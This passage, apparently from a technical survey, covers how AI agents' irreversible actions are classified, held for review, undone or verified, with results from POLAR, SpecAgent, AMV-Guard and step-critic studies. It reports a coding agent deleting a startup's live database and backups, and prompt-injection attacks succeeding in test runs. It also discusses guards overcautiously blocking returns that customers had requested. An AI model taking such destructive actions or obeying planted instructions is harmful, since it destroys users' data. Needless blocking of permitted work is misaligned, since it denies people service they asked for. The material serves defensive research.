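A deletion in April 2026 shows why the actor's authority matters. A coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that stored its data with the cloud provider Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume, so a single call deleted both. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, then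 restored it, apparently in full. PocketOS could not have restored the data without Railway's help.

Recovery can also depend on how someone makes the request. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer that deletions through the company's API were immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to recover it, so they had more protection than an agent making the equivalent API call. Railway now applies the delay more broadly.

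### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define five classes. The examples come from their tests with Git and SQLite, a small database system.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Show the changes selected for the next Git commit |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then notify the user | Commit changes in Git |
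| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Clear the selection of changes in Git |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without authorization | Run a command that writes to the database |

A program assigns the class before the call runs. If a call has several effects, the least recoverable one determines its class, and an unknown call counts as R4. The program can lower the class when the arguments show that the call has a narrower effect. This requires care, because even a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can call a function that changes something.

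An operator can also lower a private file edit to R1 by saving a copy first. If the program can't confirm that the copy exists, the edit returns to its original class. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a message to an outsider.

### Disagreements between labels

The classes are only as reliable as each tool's label. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. They labelled 62% of the tools R0 and 21% R4. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of calls are irreversible. This share is much lower, probably because agents mostly use harmless tools, though the two definitions also differ.

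MCP tools can carry labels indicating whether they only read data, might destroy something or contact outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the resulting classes differed from those in the registry. For 41 tools, relying on the labels would require an approval that the registry does not. For another 20, it would skip an approval that the registry requires. Ten of those 20 were labelled read-only, although the registry classes them as irreversible.

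The registry may also be wrong, so these differences are not an error rate. The team drafted it with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, his ratings matched the registry's for only 75, were higher for 67, and were lower for six. Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so the authors don't treat the review as independent or use it to estimate accuracy.

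Most of the disagreement is in the middle classes. Sufi's ratings matched 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels, but only one of 31 R1 labels. The R1 mismatch matters in practice because R1 is the class of state-changing actions that an agent may take without asking. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the overall match from 51% to about 74%.

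The classes also didn't reduce the number of approvals. Across 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the team's policy would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 if every write had needed approval.

In 29 runs, an attacker's planted instructions had succeeded and the team could identify the action responsible. The policy would have paused all 29 of those actions, while the simple rule would have paused 18. The policy would have paused the other 11 only because it treats web requests as a possible way to leak data, so they don't show that the five classes work well for ordinary changes.

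### Undoing an edit after a colleague's change

Waghmare and Sufi also tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restores a copy saved before the edit. The second restores that copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third is a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy and the agent's version to separate the agent's edit from later ones.

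| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file as it is | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

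The results were the same for all four versions of the file. Restoring the saved copy always brings back the original exactly, so a test that checks only for the original state would pass even when the restore erases a colleague's work. Replit's rollback carries the same risk because it removes all code changes made after the chosen point.

The problem also occurred in Git and SQLite. When a colleague had committed after the agent, Git's usual undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch's history and left the agent's in place. When someone had added a row to a table the agent had created, deleting the table also deleted the row, yet the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

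These cases, in which one edit followed another, show that an undo command needs to check for later changes. If a colleague has changed the file since the agent's edit and a merge can't separate the edits, the safe result is to leave the mistake in place until a person can look at it. The cases were small and deliberately chosen, so they don't measure how often recovery fails in practice.

### Compensating actions

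When nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may still repair most of the damage. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas, which split a long database transaction into steps, each with a compensating action. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a visa, it can cancel the hotel and then the flight, though the customer may still have to pay a cancellation fee.

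Zhai and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated tools. After the agent had taken a compensable action, such as making a booking, the user changed the request in a way that conflicted with that action. The system compensated for actions from the earliest conflict onwards, then continued from there. A language model gave the results an average quality score of 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 when the agent undid everything and started again. The difference was within the margin of error, but starting again discarded an average of 11.4 completed actions, compared with 0.8 when the system went back only to the earliest conflict.

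Zhai and colleagues point out that once an agent has taken a conflicting action, no algorithm can avoid the work of compensating for it. Developers can reduce that work by giving agents better tools, such as a cancellation function, or by moving steps that cannot be undone to the end of the task.

### How POLAR searches for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) requires a way to undo an action before the agent may take it. (This is a different team from the one that built Mid-Harness.) A person first uses five relations to describe how each state-changing tool is connected to possible ways of undoing it. In the table, w is the person's confidence in the relation, from 0 to 1, and ℓ is the share of the value that compensation cannot recover.

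| Relation | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the action | Turn a setting on, then off | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The action can be undone while a condition holds | Change the number of bags on the same booking | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | A further action undoes it at a cost | Change a flight and pay the price difference | w(1 − ℓ) |
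| Consumption | The action uses up something irreplaceable | Spend a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External side effect | The effect leaves the system | Email a certificate to a customer | 0 |

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR reads the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls. It goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks for an action that would undo each one. It then combines these actions into an inverse sequence π, whose score is that of its weakest step:

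φ(π) = min φ(u) over all steps u in π.

If POLAR finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it replaces the agent's message with a refusal.

Suppose an airline refunds a cancelled ticket minus a 20% fee, and the person who wrote the relation gave it a weight of 0.9. Booking the ticket then scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, so POLAR rejects it. Adding a baggage change with a score of 0.99 doesn't change the result, because the weakest step still scores 0.72. If the fee were 10%, the booking would score 0.81 and POLAR would allow it.

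The score combines the size of the loss with how sure the person is, so a certain loss of 28% and a free cancellation that the person is only 72% sure about both score 0.72. Taking the minimum also hides accumulated costs. Ten bookings that each score 0.81 still score 0.81 together, although cancelling all of them would mean paying the fee ten times.

POLAR doesn't run the inverse sequence or simulate the state after the action, so the sequence is only a plausible recovery plan. It can fail if a tool's description is wrong or incomplete.

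### Results on customer-service tasks

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with simulated customers in three domains. Each model attempted 50 tasks three times in each domain, with and without POLAR. The table shows the average reward before and after adding POLAR.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
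| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

On airline tasks, POLAR raised the reward of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 and lowered it for the two strongest. On retail tasks, it helped only Llama-3.1-8B and roughly halved the rewards of the two strongest models. Across all three domains, POLAR improved eight of the 18 results.

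Many runs ended in technical errors, and the averages leave those out. The team therefore also compared only the attempts that finished both with and without POLAR. In that comparison, four gains and four losses had confidence intervals that excluded zero. Three of the gains were on airline tasks, and three of the losses were on retail tasks.

The airline gains may not come from the search for an inverse sequence. A version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses blocked almost every change, because the airline relations include no exact inverses. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. This could happen if the right response to many airline tasks is to change nothing, because a weak agent then scores higher when it can't make changes.

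### Reversibility, correctness and severity

Blocking an irreversible action can mean blocking the task the user asked for. POLAR blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to return delivered items and 103 attempts to exchange them, because it treats both as external side effects. But a customer who asks to return a lamp wants that permanent change. The original τ-bench rules require the agent to get an explicit yes before a return, so a similar agent that followed them would already have had permission when POLAR blocked the call.

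A guard that read the conversation lowered reward much less than POLAR did. Kang and colleagues adapted it from InferAct, an earlier system in which a language model examines the agent's actions before execution. With this guard, gpt-oss-120B's reward in retail was 0.401, compared with 0.213 with POLAR and 0.455 without a guard. POLAR can also ask the customer to confirm an action instead of refusing it, but the team withheld the results for that version because their saved records contradicted each other.

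An action's reversibility depends on whether anyone can undo it afterwards, not on whether it is correct for the task. Web-Shepherd and SWE-Verifier mainly estimate whether an action advances the task, so they could approve a correct return and reject an incorrect one. POLAR would reject both because neither can be undone, but it would let an agent change the wrong customer's baggage if the agent could change it back.

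POLAR's score does not measure severity, so it can allow a call with a higher expected loss than one it refuses. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that it has the right order for a $40 lamp, and a mistaken return would lose the full price. The expected loss is 0.02 × $40, or $0.80. If the agent is 80% sure of the date for a $400 flight change, and reversing a mistake costs 10% of the price, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × $400, or $8. With full confidence in both relations, POLAR would score the flight change 0.9 and allow it, but score the return 0 and refuse it.

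An action can also do serious harm before anyone reverses it. An administrator can switch a payment system back on after an hour, but the shop has lost an hour of sales. Waghmare and Sufi therefore place changes to access and availability in R3 even when the setting is easy to restore. They recommend using their classes alongside limits based on severity and authorization.

Severity alone is a poor basis for deciding when to ask, at least in the paper's recorded runs. A rule of asking only before high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 requests in ordinary runs, 43% fewer than the paper's policy, but it would have paused only nine of the 29 actions linked to attacks.

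### Magentic-UI's action guard

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that leaves the decision to the user. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the guard asks the user to approve it. Scrolling never is, so the guard allows it. Clicking a button may be, so the guard sends the proposed click to a language model, which decides whether the user has to approve it.

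This suits websites better than POLAR's relations do, because the same click action can open a menu or place an order. It also avoids POLAR's problem in retail, since a user who wants a return can approve it. But the user sees an uncertain action only if the judge flags it, so if the judge misclassifies a "Confirm" button as harmless, the click goes through without approval. The automated benchmarks ran without a user to approve actions, so they don't show how often this happens.

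Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve an item before it went into the cart, while four wanted to approve payments. One of those four also wanted to approve emails, and another wanted to approve subscriptions. Four participants asked for a third option besides approving or rejecting an action, to keep the order but correct a detail before the agent pays.

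## Holding the first state-changing call for review: SpecAgent

A large model can review a risky call more cheaply than a person can, and can also correct it. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecAgent, a system in which a small model carries out most of the task and a large model reviews its work just before the agent changes anything.

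### Why review comes just before the first write

Wang and colleagues conclude that the review belongs immediately before the first write, or state-changing call. Software can discard a wrong lookup by deleting it from the agent's history, but it has to stop a wrong refund before the call runs. Reviewing every lookup as well would use the large model's time on mistakes that are easy to discard.

The small model can't draft the whole task in advance, because each call depends on what earlier calls returned. SpecAgent therefore lets the model execute reads for real as it drafts. The model has to stop at the first write, since every later step would depend on the result of that write.

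Another assumption in the argument is that reviewing a step takes less time than generating it. A language model generates text one token at a time and reads its weights from memory for each token. It can process a whole segment of existing text in a single pass, so the large model reads the draft quickly and then generates only a short verdict.

### Draft, verify, repair

Suppose a customer wants a refund. The small model finds her account, reads the order and checks the refund policy, then proposes to exchange the item. SpecAgent executes the three reads but holds the exchange. The large model reads the history and all four steps, accepts the first three and replaces the exchange with a refund.

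The verdict contains the number of steps accepted, a reason for the first rejection and, if possible, a replacement call. Once the large model rejects a step, SpecAgent discards everything after it, because the later steps may rest on the mistake. If the large model accepts the whole segment, SpecAgent executes the held call.

A program checks that the replacement has valid arguments and that the environment accepts it. If the replacement fails this check, or the large model hasn't written one, the large model takes a separate turn to repair the step. The small model then resumes drafting.

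The large model accepts any reasonable next step, even if it would have chosen a different one. When Wang and colleagues required each step to match exactly what the large model would have done, the success rate on retail tasks fell from 87.7% to 82.5% and computation rose by 70%.

### The cost formula

Let p be the chance that the large model accepts each drafted step, and n the number of steps in a reviewed segment. Let v be the cost of a verdict, d the cost of generating an ordinary step with the large model, and ρ the share of rejections that need a separate repair. The large model's cost per committed step, relative to doing everything itself, is

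R = [(1 − p)/(1 − pⁿ)] × v/d + ρ(1 − p).

A review commits every step the large model accepts, plus a repair if the large model rejects one. It therefore commits at least k steps whenever the large model accepts the first k − 1, which happens with probability pᵏ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities for k from 1 to n gives an average of (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) committed steps per review.

Suppose the large model accepts 90% of steps, segments have six steps, a verdict costs half as much as an ordinary step, and one rejection in five needs a separate repair. Each review then commits 4.7 steps on average. Verdicts add 0.5/4.7, or about 10.7% of the cost of an ordinary step, per committed step. Repairs add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, for a total of about 13%.

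The total time, including the small model's drafting, is R + κn(1 − p)/(1 − pⁿ), where κ is the small model's time per step divided by the large model's. The last column uses κ = 1/4.

| Drafted steps accepted | Steps committed per review | Large model's relative cost | Relative total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7 | 13% | 45% |
| 70% | 2.9 | 23% | 74% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 35% | 112% |
| None | 1.0 | 70% | 220% |

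Even if the large model rejects every drafted step, it does less work, but the customer waits more than twice as long because the small model drafts six steps for every step that is kept.

The formula assumes that each step is equally likely to fail. But the reviewer has instructions to accept a completed read unless the tool or its required arguments are invalid, so most rejections probably fall on the held write at the end. If so, SpecAgent loses less of each draft than the formula predicts.

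### Success, time and computation

Wang and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model about 100 times its size. They tested the pair on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, business workflows from AutomationBench and food-delivery tasks from VitaBench. The last two columns compare SpecAgent with the large model alone.

| Benchmark | Small model alone | Large model alone | SpecAgent | Time | Computation |
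|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% | 130% |
| Retail | 80.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 54% | 138% |
| AutomationBench | 6.8% | 15.2% | 10.5% | 57% | 138% |
| VitaBench | 34.0% | 48.0% | 44.5% | 69% | 187% |

SpecAgent matched the large model on airline tasks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 points worse to 5.3 points better, and the large model led the small one by only six points there. On AutomationBench and VitaBench, where the small model was much weaker, SpecAgent recovered 44% and 75% of the gap between the two models.

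SpecAgent saves time but not computation, because the large model has to process the history again at each review. On a server handling more than about 37 requests at once, the extra computation would start to add time as well.

Repairs also required more text from the large model when the small model struggled. On airline tasks, the large model reviewed about once every seven committed steps and generated 17% as much text as it did alone. On AutomationBench, nearly three-quarters of reviews led to a separate repair, each about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step, and the large model generated 53% as much text as it did alone.

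SpecAgent also ran on 101 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers. With three large models, it recovered 53–75% of the gap and lowered the bill for the large model to 59–81%. It saved almost no time with one model and took longer with the other two. A judge graded only the final answers, so a harmful write along the way might not have lowered the score. The other three benchmarks use simulated environments, so none of the results measure permanent damage.

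### Holding calls by type or by confidence

SWE-Verifier intervenes when a proposed command gets a low score, whereas SpecAgent holds every write. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared similar rules for software that predicts an agent's next call from the user's past calls and may run it before the agent's model confirms it. In simulated streams of 400 calls, running every prediction caused 124 wrong irreversible actions on average. Running irreversible calls only when the prediction closely resembled a past request still caused 40. Holding every call labeled unsafe caused none.

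The zero follows from the rule and covers only actions taken before confirmation. The more useful result is that similarity to past requests was a poor sign that a prediction was correct, since a prediction can match yesterday's request almost perfectly and still have the wrong recipient. A verifier that reads the task might do better than this similarity-based measure of confidence.

Another comparison suggests that running state-changing calls without a hold can lower the success rate. Wang and colleagues adapted the published code of Speculative Actions, which guesses the customer's next message and runs the calls needed to answer it. The code ran writes as well as reads, and it succeeded on 48.5% of retail tasks, compared with 80.4% for the small model. The team did not investigate the cause, and wrong guesses added to the agent's history may also have contributed.

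If software can copy the sandbox, a state-changing call can run without waiting. *AOSpec* (2026) runs predicted actions in isolated copies and keeps a result only if the agent chooses the same action from the same state.

### Reads that disclose information

Deleting a read from the agent's history doesn't delete it from anyone else's records. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent that looks ahead might also search for eviction law and personal loans. Even if it never uses the results, the search companies have a record suggesting the user is in financial trouble.

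The team gave a model the record a service provider would see and asked it to identify the sensitive subject behind each of 30 invented tasks. The model succeeded 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97% when the agent also made speculative ones. Restricting speculation to read-only tools left the success rate at 97%. Replacing revealing search terms with general ones before sending each search lowered it to 53%.

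SpecAgent drafts one sequence of calls instead of exploring several at once, so it should disclose less. But a wrong lookup in a medical database still reveals information to the provider. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that outside services may keep traces of rejected reads, and promise only that no call classified as a write runs before review.

### Steps without a review

If the small model drafts six steps without a write (eight on AutomationBench), SpecAgent adds them to the history without review. The large model can still notice a wrong lookup when it reviews a later write, but it can no longer remove the lookup. On MCP-Atlas, the software also shortens old tool results before the review, which could cut the line that reveals the mistake.

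On τ²-bench and VitaBench, the small model's replies to the customer also go out unreviewed, although nobody can take them back. If it wrongly tells a customer that her order doesn't qualify for a refund, there is no write to hold, and the large model may never review the error. When Wang and colleagues tried holding replies on retail tasks, the number of calls to the large model more than tripled, runs took longer than with the large model alone, and the success rate fell. Reviewing every segment, including those with only reads, had similar effects.

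The large model's repairs get no second review either. It writes its verdicts without a separate reasoning phase, and its instructions require a replacement call whenever it can specify a useful one, even if that call is a write. The program's check would reject a refund for an order number that doesn't exist, but not a refund for the wrong one of the customer's orders.

A verifier that reviews every state-changing call can still make mistakes. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested such a verifier on airline tasks. In one case, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and only the airline's software stopped the payment. In another, it blocked a change because the customer had confirmed it in a full sentence instead of with the single word "yes".

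### Mislabelled tools

SpecAgent can hold a state-changing call for review only if its adapter, the software that connects it to the tools, recognizes that the call changes state. For the benchmarks, Wang and colleagues classified the tools from their documentation, observed effects or existing labels. A developer who connects an agent to unfamiliar MCP servers may have only the labels the servers supply.

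Many tools have no labels. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools and found no labels on 26% of them. Excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools raises the share to 47%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports 58.8% for a smaller random sample. MCP treats an unlabelled tool as a possible write by default, so an adapter that followed this rule would be safe but would hold many harmless lookups, which removes much of the saving.

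A wrong label is more dangerous than a missing one. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications and calculated what would happen if every application asked for approval unless a label marked the tool read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of pairs, the call would still run without approval because of the tool's label. SpecAgent would miss fewer of these calls, since it also holds writes labelled non-destructive.

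### Checking a remembered fact before acting

SpecAgent's reviewer can replace a held write with a lookup, but it has no rule for when a lookup is worth making. AMV-Guard, from a different team (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), provides such a rule for facts an agent remembers from earlier sessions. Their paper, *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, gives the example of an agent that stored a shipping address 60 days ago. The agent might reasonably use the address unchecked to send printed documents, but confirm it before sending something valuable.

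AMV-Guard evaluates possible checks only when the agent proposes a state-changing action. It identifies the facts the action depends on and estimates the chance that each is wrong. It runs a check only if the result could change what the agent does and the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

Suppose there is a 28% chance that the address is wrong, declining to ship costs $10, and a check costs $1 and is right 90% of the time. If a lost parcel would cost $5, the expected loss from shipping is $1.40. If the check indicated that the address was wrong, that loss would rise to $3.89, still less than the cost of declining. The agent would ship either way, so it shouldn't pay for the check.

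If a lost parcel would cost $100, shipping unchecked has an expected loss of $28, so without a check the agent would decline and lose $10. A check confirms the address 67.6% of the time and lowers the chance of an error to 4.1%, so the agent can ship at an expected loss of $4.14. Otherwise it declines. The total expected cost, including the check, is

1 + 0.676 × 4.14 + 0.324 × 10 = $7.04,

which is $2.96 less than declining immediately.

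If a lost parcel would cost $1,000, the expected loss is about $41 even after a confirmation. No answer from the check would make shipping worthwhile, so the agent should decline without checking. With these figures, the agent should ship without checking when the possible loss is below about $17, check when it is between $17 and $206, and decline above that.

Sometimes an action depends on two uncertain facts, so checking only one doesn't help. AMV-Guard therefore evaluates pairs of checks when no single check is worth running. In a test with ToolSandbox, a simulated phone environment, this raised the share of safe actions that the guard allowed from 17% to 100%.

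In the main ToolSandbox test, AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that chose all its checks in advance. Neither version approved a harmful action among the cases its gate could judge, and both allowed every safe one. But 7% of all AMV-Guard runs still ended in harm, counting those where the agent had chosen the wrong action to begin with.

The results were weaker on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, where the team transferred only the decision rule. Checking costs fell by 21.3%, but AMV-Guard approved harmful actions in 7.9% of cases. Agents completed 28.0% of tasks with AMV-Guard, 30.5% with the fixed checks and 35.5% with no gate.

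AMV-Guard can't check a fact that it failed to identify as relevant, and someone has to enter the cost of each mistake. If a developer entered $100 for a parcel worth $5,000, the agent in the example would check the address once and ship if the check confirmed it, although the expected loss after that check would be about $207.

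## When an accurate critic makes the agent worse: the intervention experiments of 2026

Holding a refund for review helps only if the reviewer can tell a correct refund from an incorrect one. Two benchmarks from early 2026 measure how often models judge single steps correctly. But accurate judgements are not enough. In experiments from February 2026, a critic with excellent test scores lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

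### How often step judgements are right

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 test cases built from four sets of tool-use tasks. Each case includes the history so far, a correct call and a plausible wrong one. The verifier has to pick the correct call, so random guessing would score 50%.

The team collected the wrong calls in two ways. For some tasks, a model followed a known solution and proposed its own call at each step. The team kept the calls that differed from the solution. For other tasks, an agent attempted the whole task, and a language model found the first mistake in each failed run and wrote a correction. Three models then checked the pairs of wrong and correct calls.

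| Verifier | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO, 4B | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

ToolPRM-GRPO is the team's own verifier, a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning on other cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox. Its lead comes entirely from BFCL. On GTA and ToolTalk, which its training data did not include, it averages 79%, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

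The low BFCL scores are odd, because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two of the three models that checked the labels. One example, in which an agent has to copy files into a backup folder, suggests a reason. The "cp" tool normally accepts file paths, but here it accepts only names in the current folder, so the correct call is to change folder first. A general model could easily miss this restriction, while a verifier trained on BFCL could learn it.

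The team used various models as verifiers to choose among eight candidates. Models that scored below 50% on the benchmark often lowered the agent's success rate.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as following a valid link to a page that is down. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

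The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, matched 81.6% of the labels. But it correctly located the first mistake, or recognized that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The second figure matters more for a verifier that has to stop a mistake before others follow from it. Both figures are optimistic for live use, because the models read the whole run, including what happened after each step.

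The two models that Fan and colleagues examined most closely gave +1 to too many steps. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* reports a similar bias for computer use. With one standard prompt, Qwen3.6-27B approved 95.1% of good actions but rejected only 36.6% of bad ones.

Fan and colleagues cite mistaken emails and deleted files as reasons step verification matters for agents. But their labels don't record severity, so a mistaken email and a badly chosen search both get −1.

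### The threshold for a permanent action

Suppose a verifier estimates that a proposed refund has a probability b of being wrong. Let L be the loss if a wrong refund goes out, and C the cost of rejecting a correct one, such as a short delay. Executing the refund has an expected cost of bL, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − b)C. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

b > C/(C + L).

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong refund loses $99 and a needless rejection costs $1, the threshold is 1%. If the agent is changing a setting it can easily change back, the loss from a wrong change (L) may be smaller than the harm from a needless rejection (C), and the threshold rises above 50%.

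A 1% threshold works only if about one in a hundred actions with an estimated risk of 1% is wrong. Neither benchmark measures this. A verifier that calls too many steps good may give a wrong refund an estimated risk well below 1%.

Changing the critic's prompt can also shift the balance between wrong approvals and wrong rejections. With one prompt in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, GPT-5 approved 92.3% of good actions and rejected 61.6% of bad ones. With another, it approved 64.8% and rejected 86.0%. If one proposal in five is bad, the first prompt leads to 7.7 wrong approvals and 6.2 wrong rejections per 100 proposals, and the second to 2.8 and 28.2. The first prompt has higher overall accuracy on the benchmark, 77.7% to 74.9%, but the second is better if a wrong approval does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

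This calculation treats a wrong rejection as a fixed, small cost. For some agents, a single needless correction can cost the whole task.

### A critic trained on final outcomes

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic, based on Qwen3-0.6B, on 7,636 steps from question-answering runs. They labeled every step with the final result of its run, so the critic predicts whether the run will fail rather than whether the latest action was a mistake.

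On new tasks, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gave a random step from a failed run a higher risk of failure than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. However, the 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, and the critic may have done well partly by recognizing hard tasks. That would help it predict failure but not identify which action to change.

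Vasudev and colleagues tested two interventions for when the critic estimated the risk of failure at more than 60%. In the first, software undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the second, a form of forward correction, the action stood and the agent received a warning that the action might lead to failure. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions.

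If an intervention always prevented the failure, a 60% threshold would be right when a missed failure did two-thirds as much harm as a needless intervention. When the action is permanent, a missed failure usually does more harm than a needless intervention.

### Recoveries and disruptions

To measure the effect of a critic, run each task twice from the same starting point, once without the critic and once with it. Let p be the failure rate without the critic. Let r be the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Among N tasks, the critic recovers Npr and disrupts N(1 − p)d. The change in the success rate is therefore

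Δ = pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive when p > d/(r + d). An agent that rarely fails has few failures to recover and many successes to disrupt, so it benefits only if disruptions are much rarer than recoveries.

Vasudev and colleagues first estimated these rates in a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without the critic. The critic recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the critic should help. The predicted gain is

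0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045,

or 4.5 points. In the pilot, undoing actions gained 4.7 points.

The formula only rearranges the pilot's own counts, so the close match does not test it. The rounded figures are consistent with 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded without the critic. With the critic, nine of those 16 failed and 16 of the other 134 succeeded. Because so few runs succeeded without the critic, the true disruption rate could plausibly be from a third to three-quarters, which puts the break-even point between about 73% and 87%.

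The full evaluation, on 202 ALFWorld tasks, is a better test. Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the time, so the pilot's recovery and disruption rates predict a gain of about eight points. Undoing actions produced a gain of only one or two points.

### The main results

The table shows success rates for three agents. HotpotQA has questions that require several facts, and GAIA has harder research tasks. In each pair of figures, the first uses the critic's raw estimates, and the second uses estimates that the team calibrated to make the critic less overconfident.

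| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Last action undone | Warning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3%, 54.7% | 51.3%, 49.7% |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3%, 68.7% | 67.3%, 66.7% |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0%, 38.5% | 34.7%, 36.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5%, 12.2% | 8.9%, 10.0% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3%, 27.8% | 23.3%, 31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3%, 16.7% | 12.2%, 14.4% |
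| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9%, 6.9% | 8.6%, 7.8% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8%, 15.0% | 15.3%, 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6%, 15.8% | 15.3%, 16.5% |

On HotpotQA, interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by 26 to 29 points, far more than chance could explain. The critic was slightly less accurate on MiniMax's runs, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.94 overall. No intervention raised any agent's success rate on HotpotQA or GAIA. The smaller losses on GAIA are uncertain because it had only 30 tasks.

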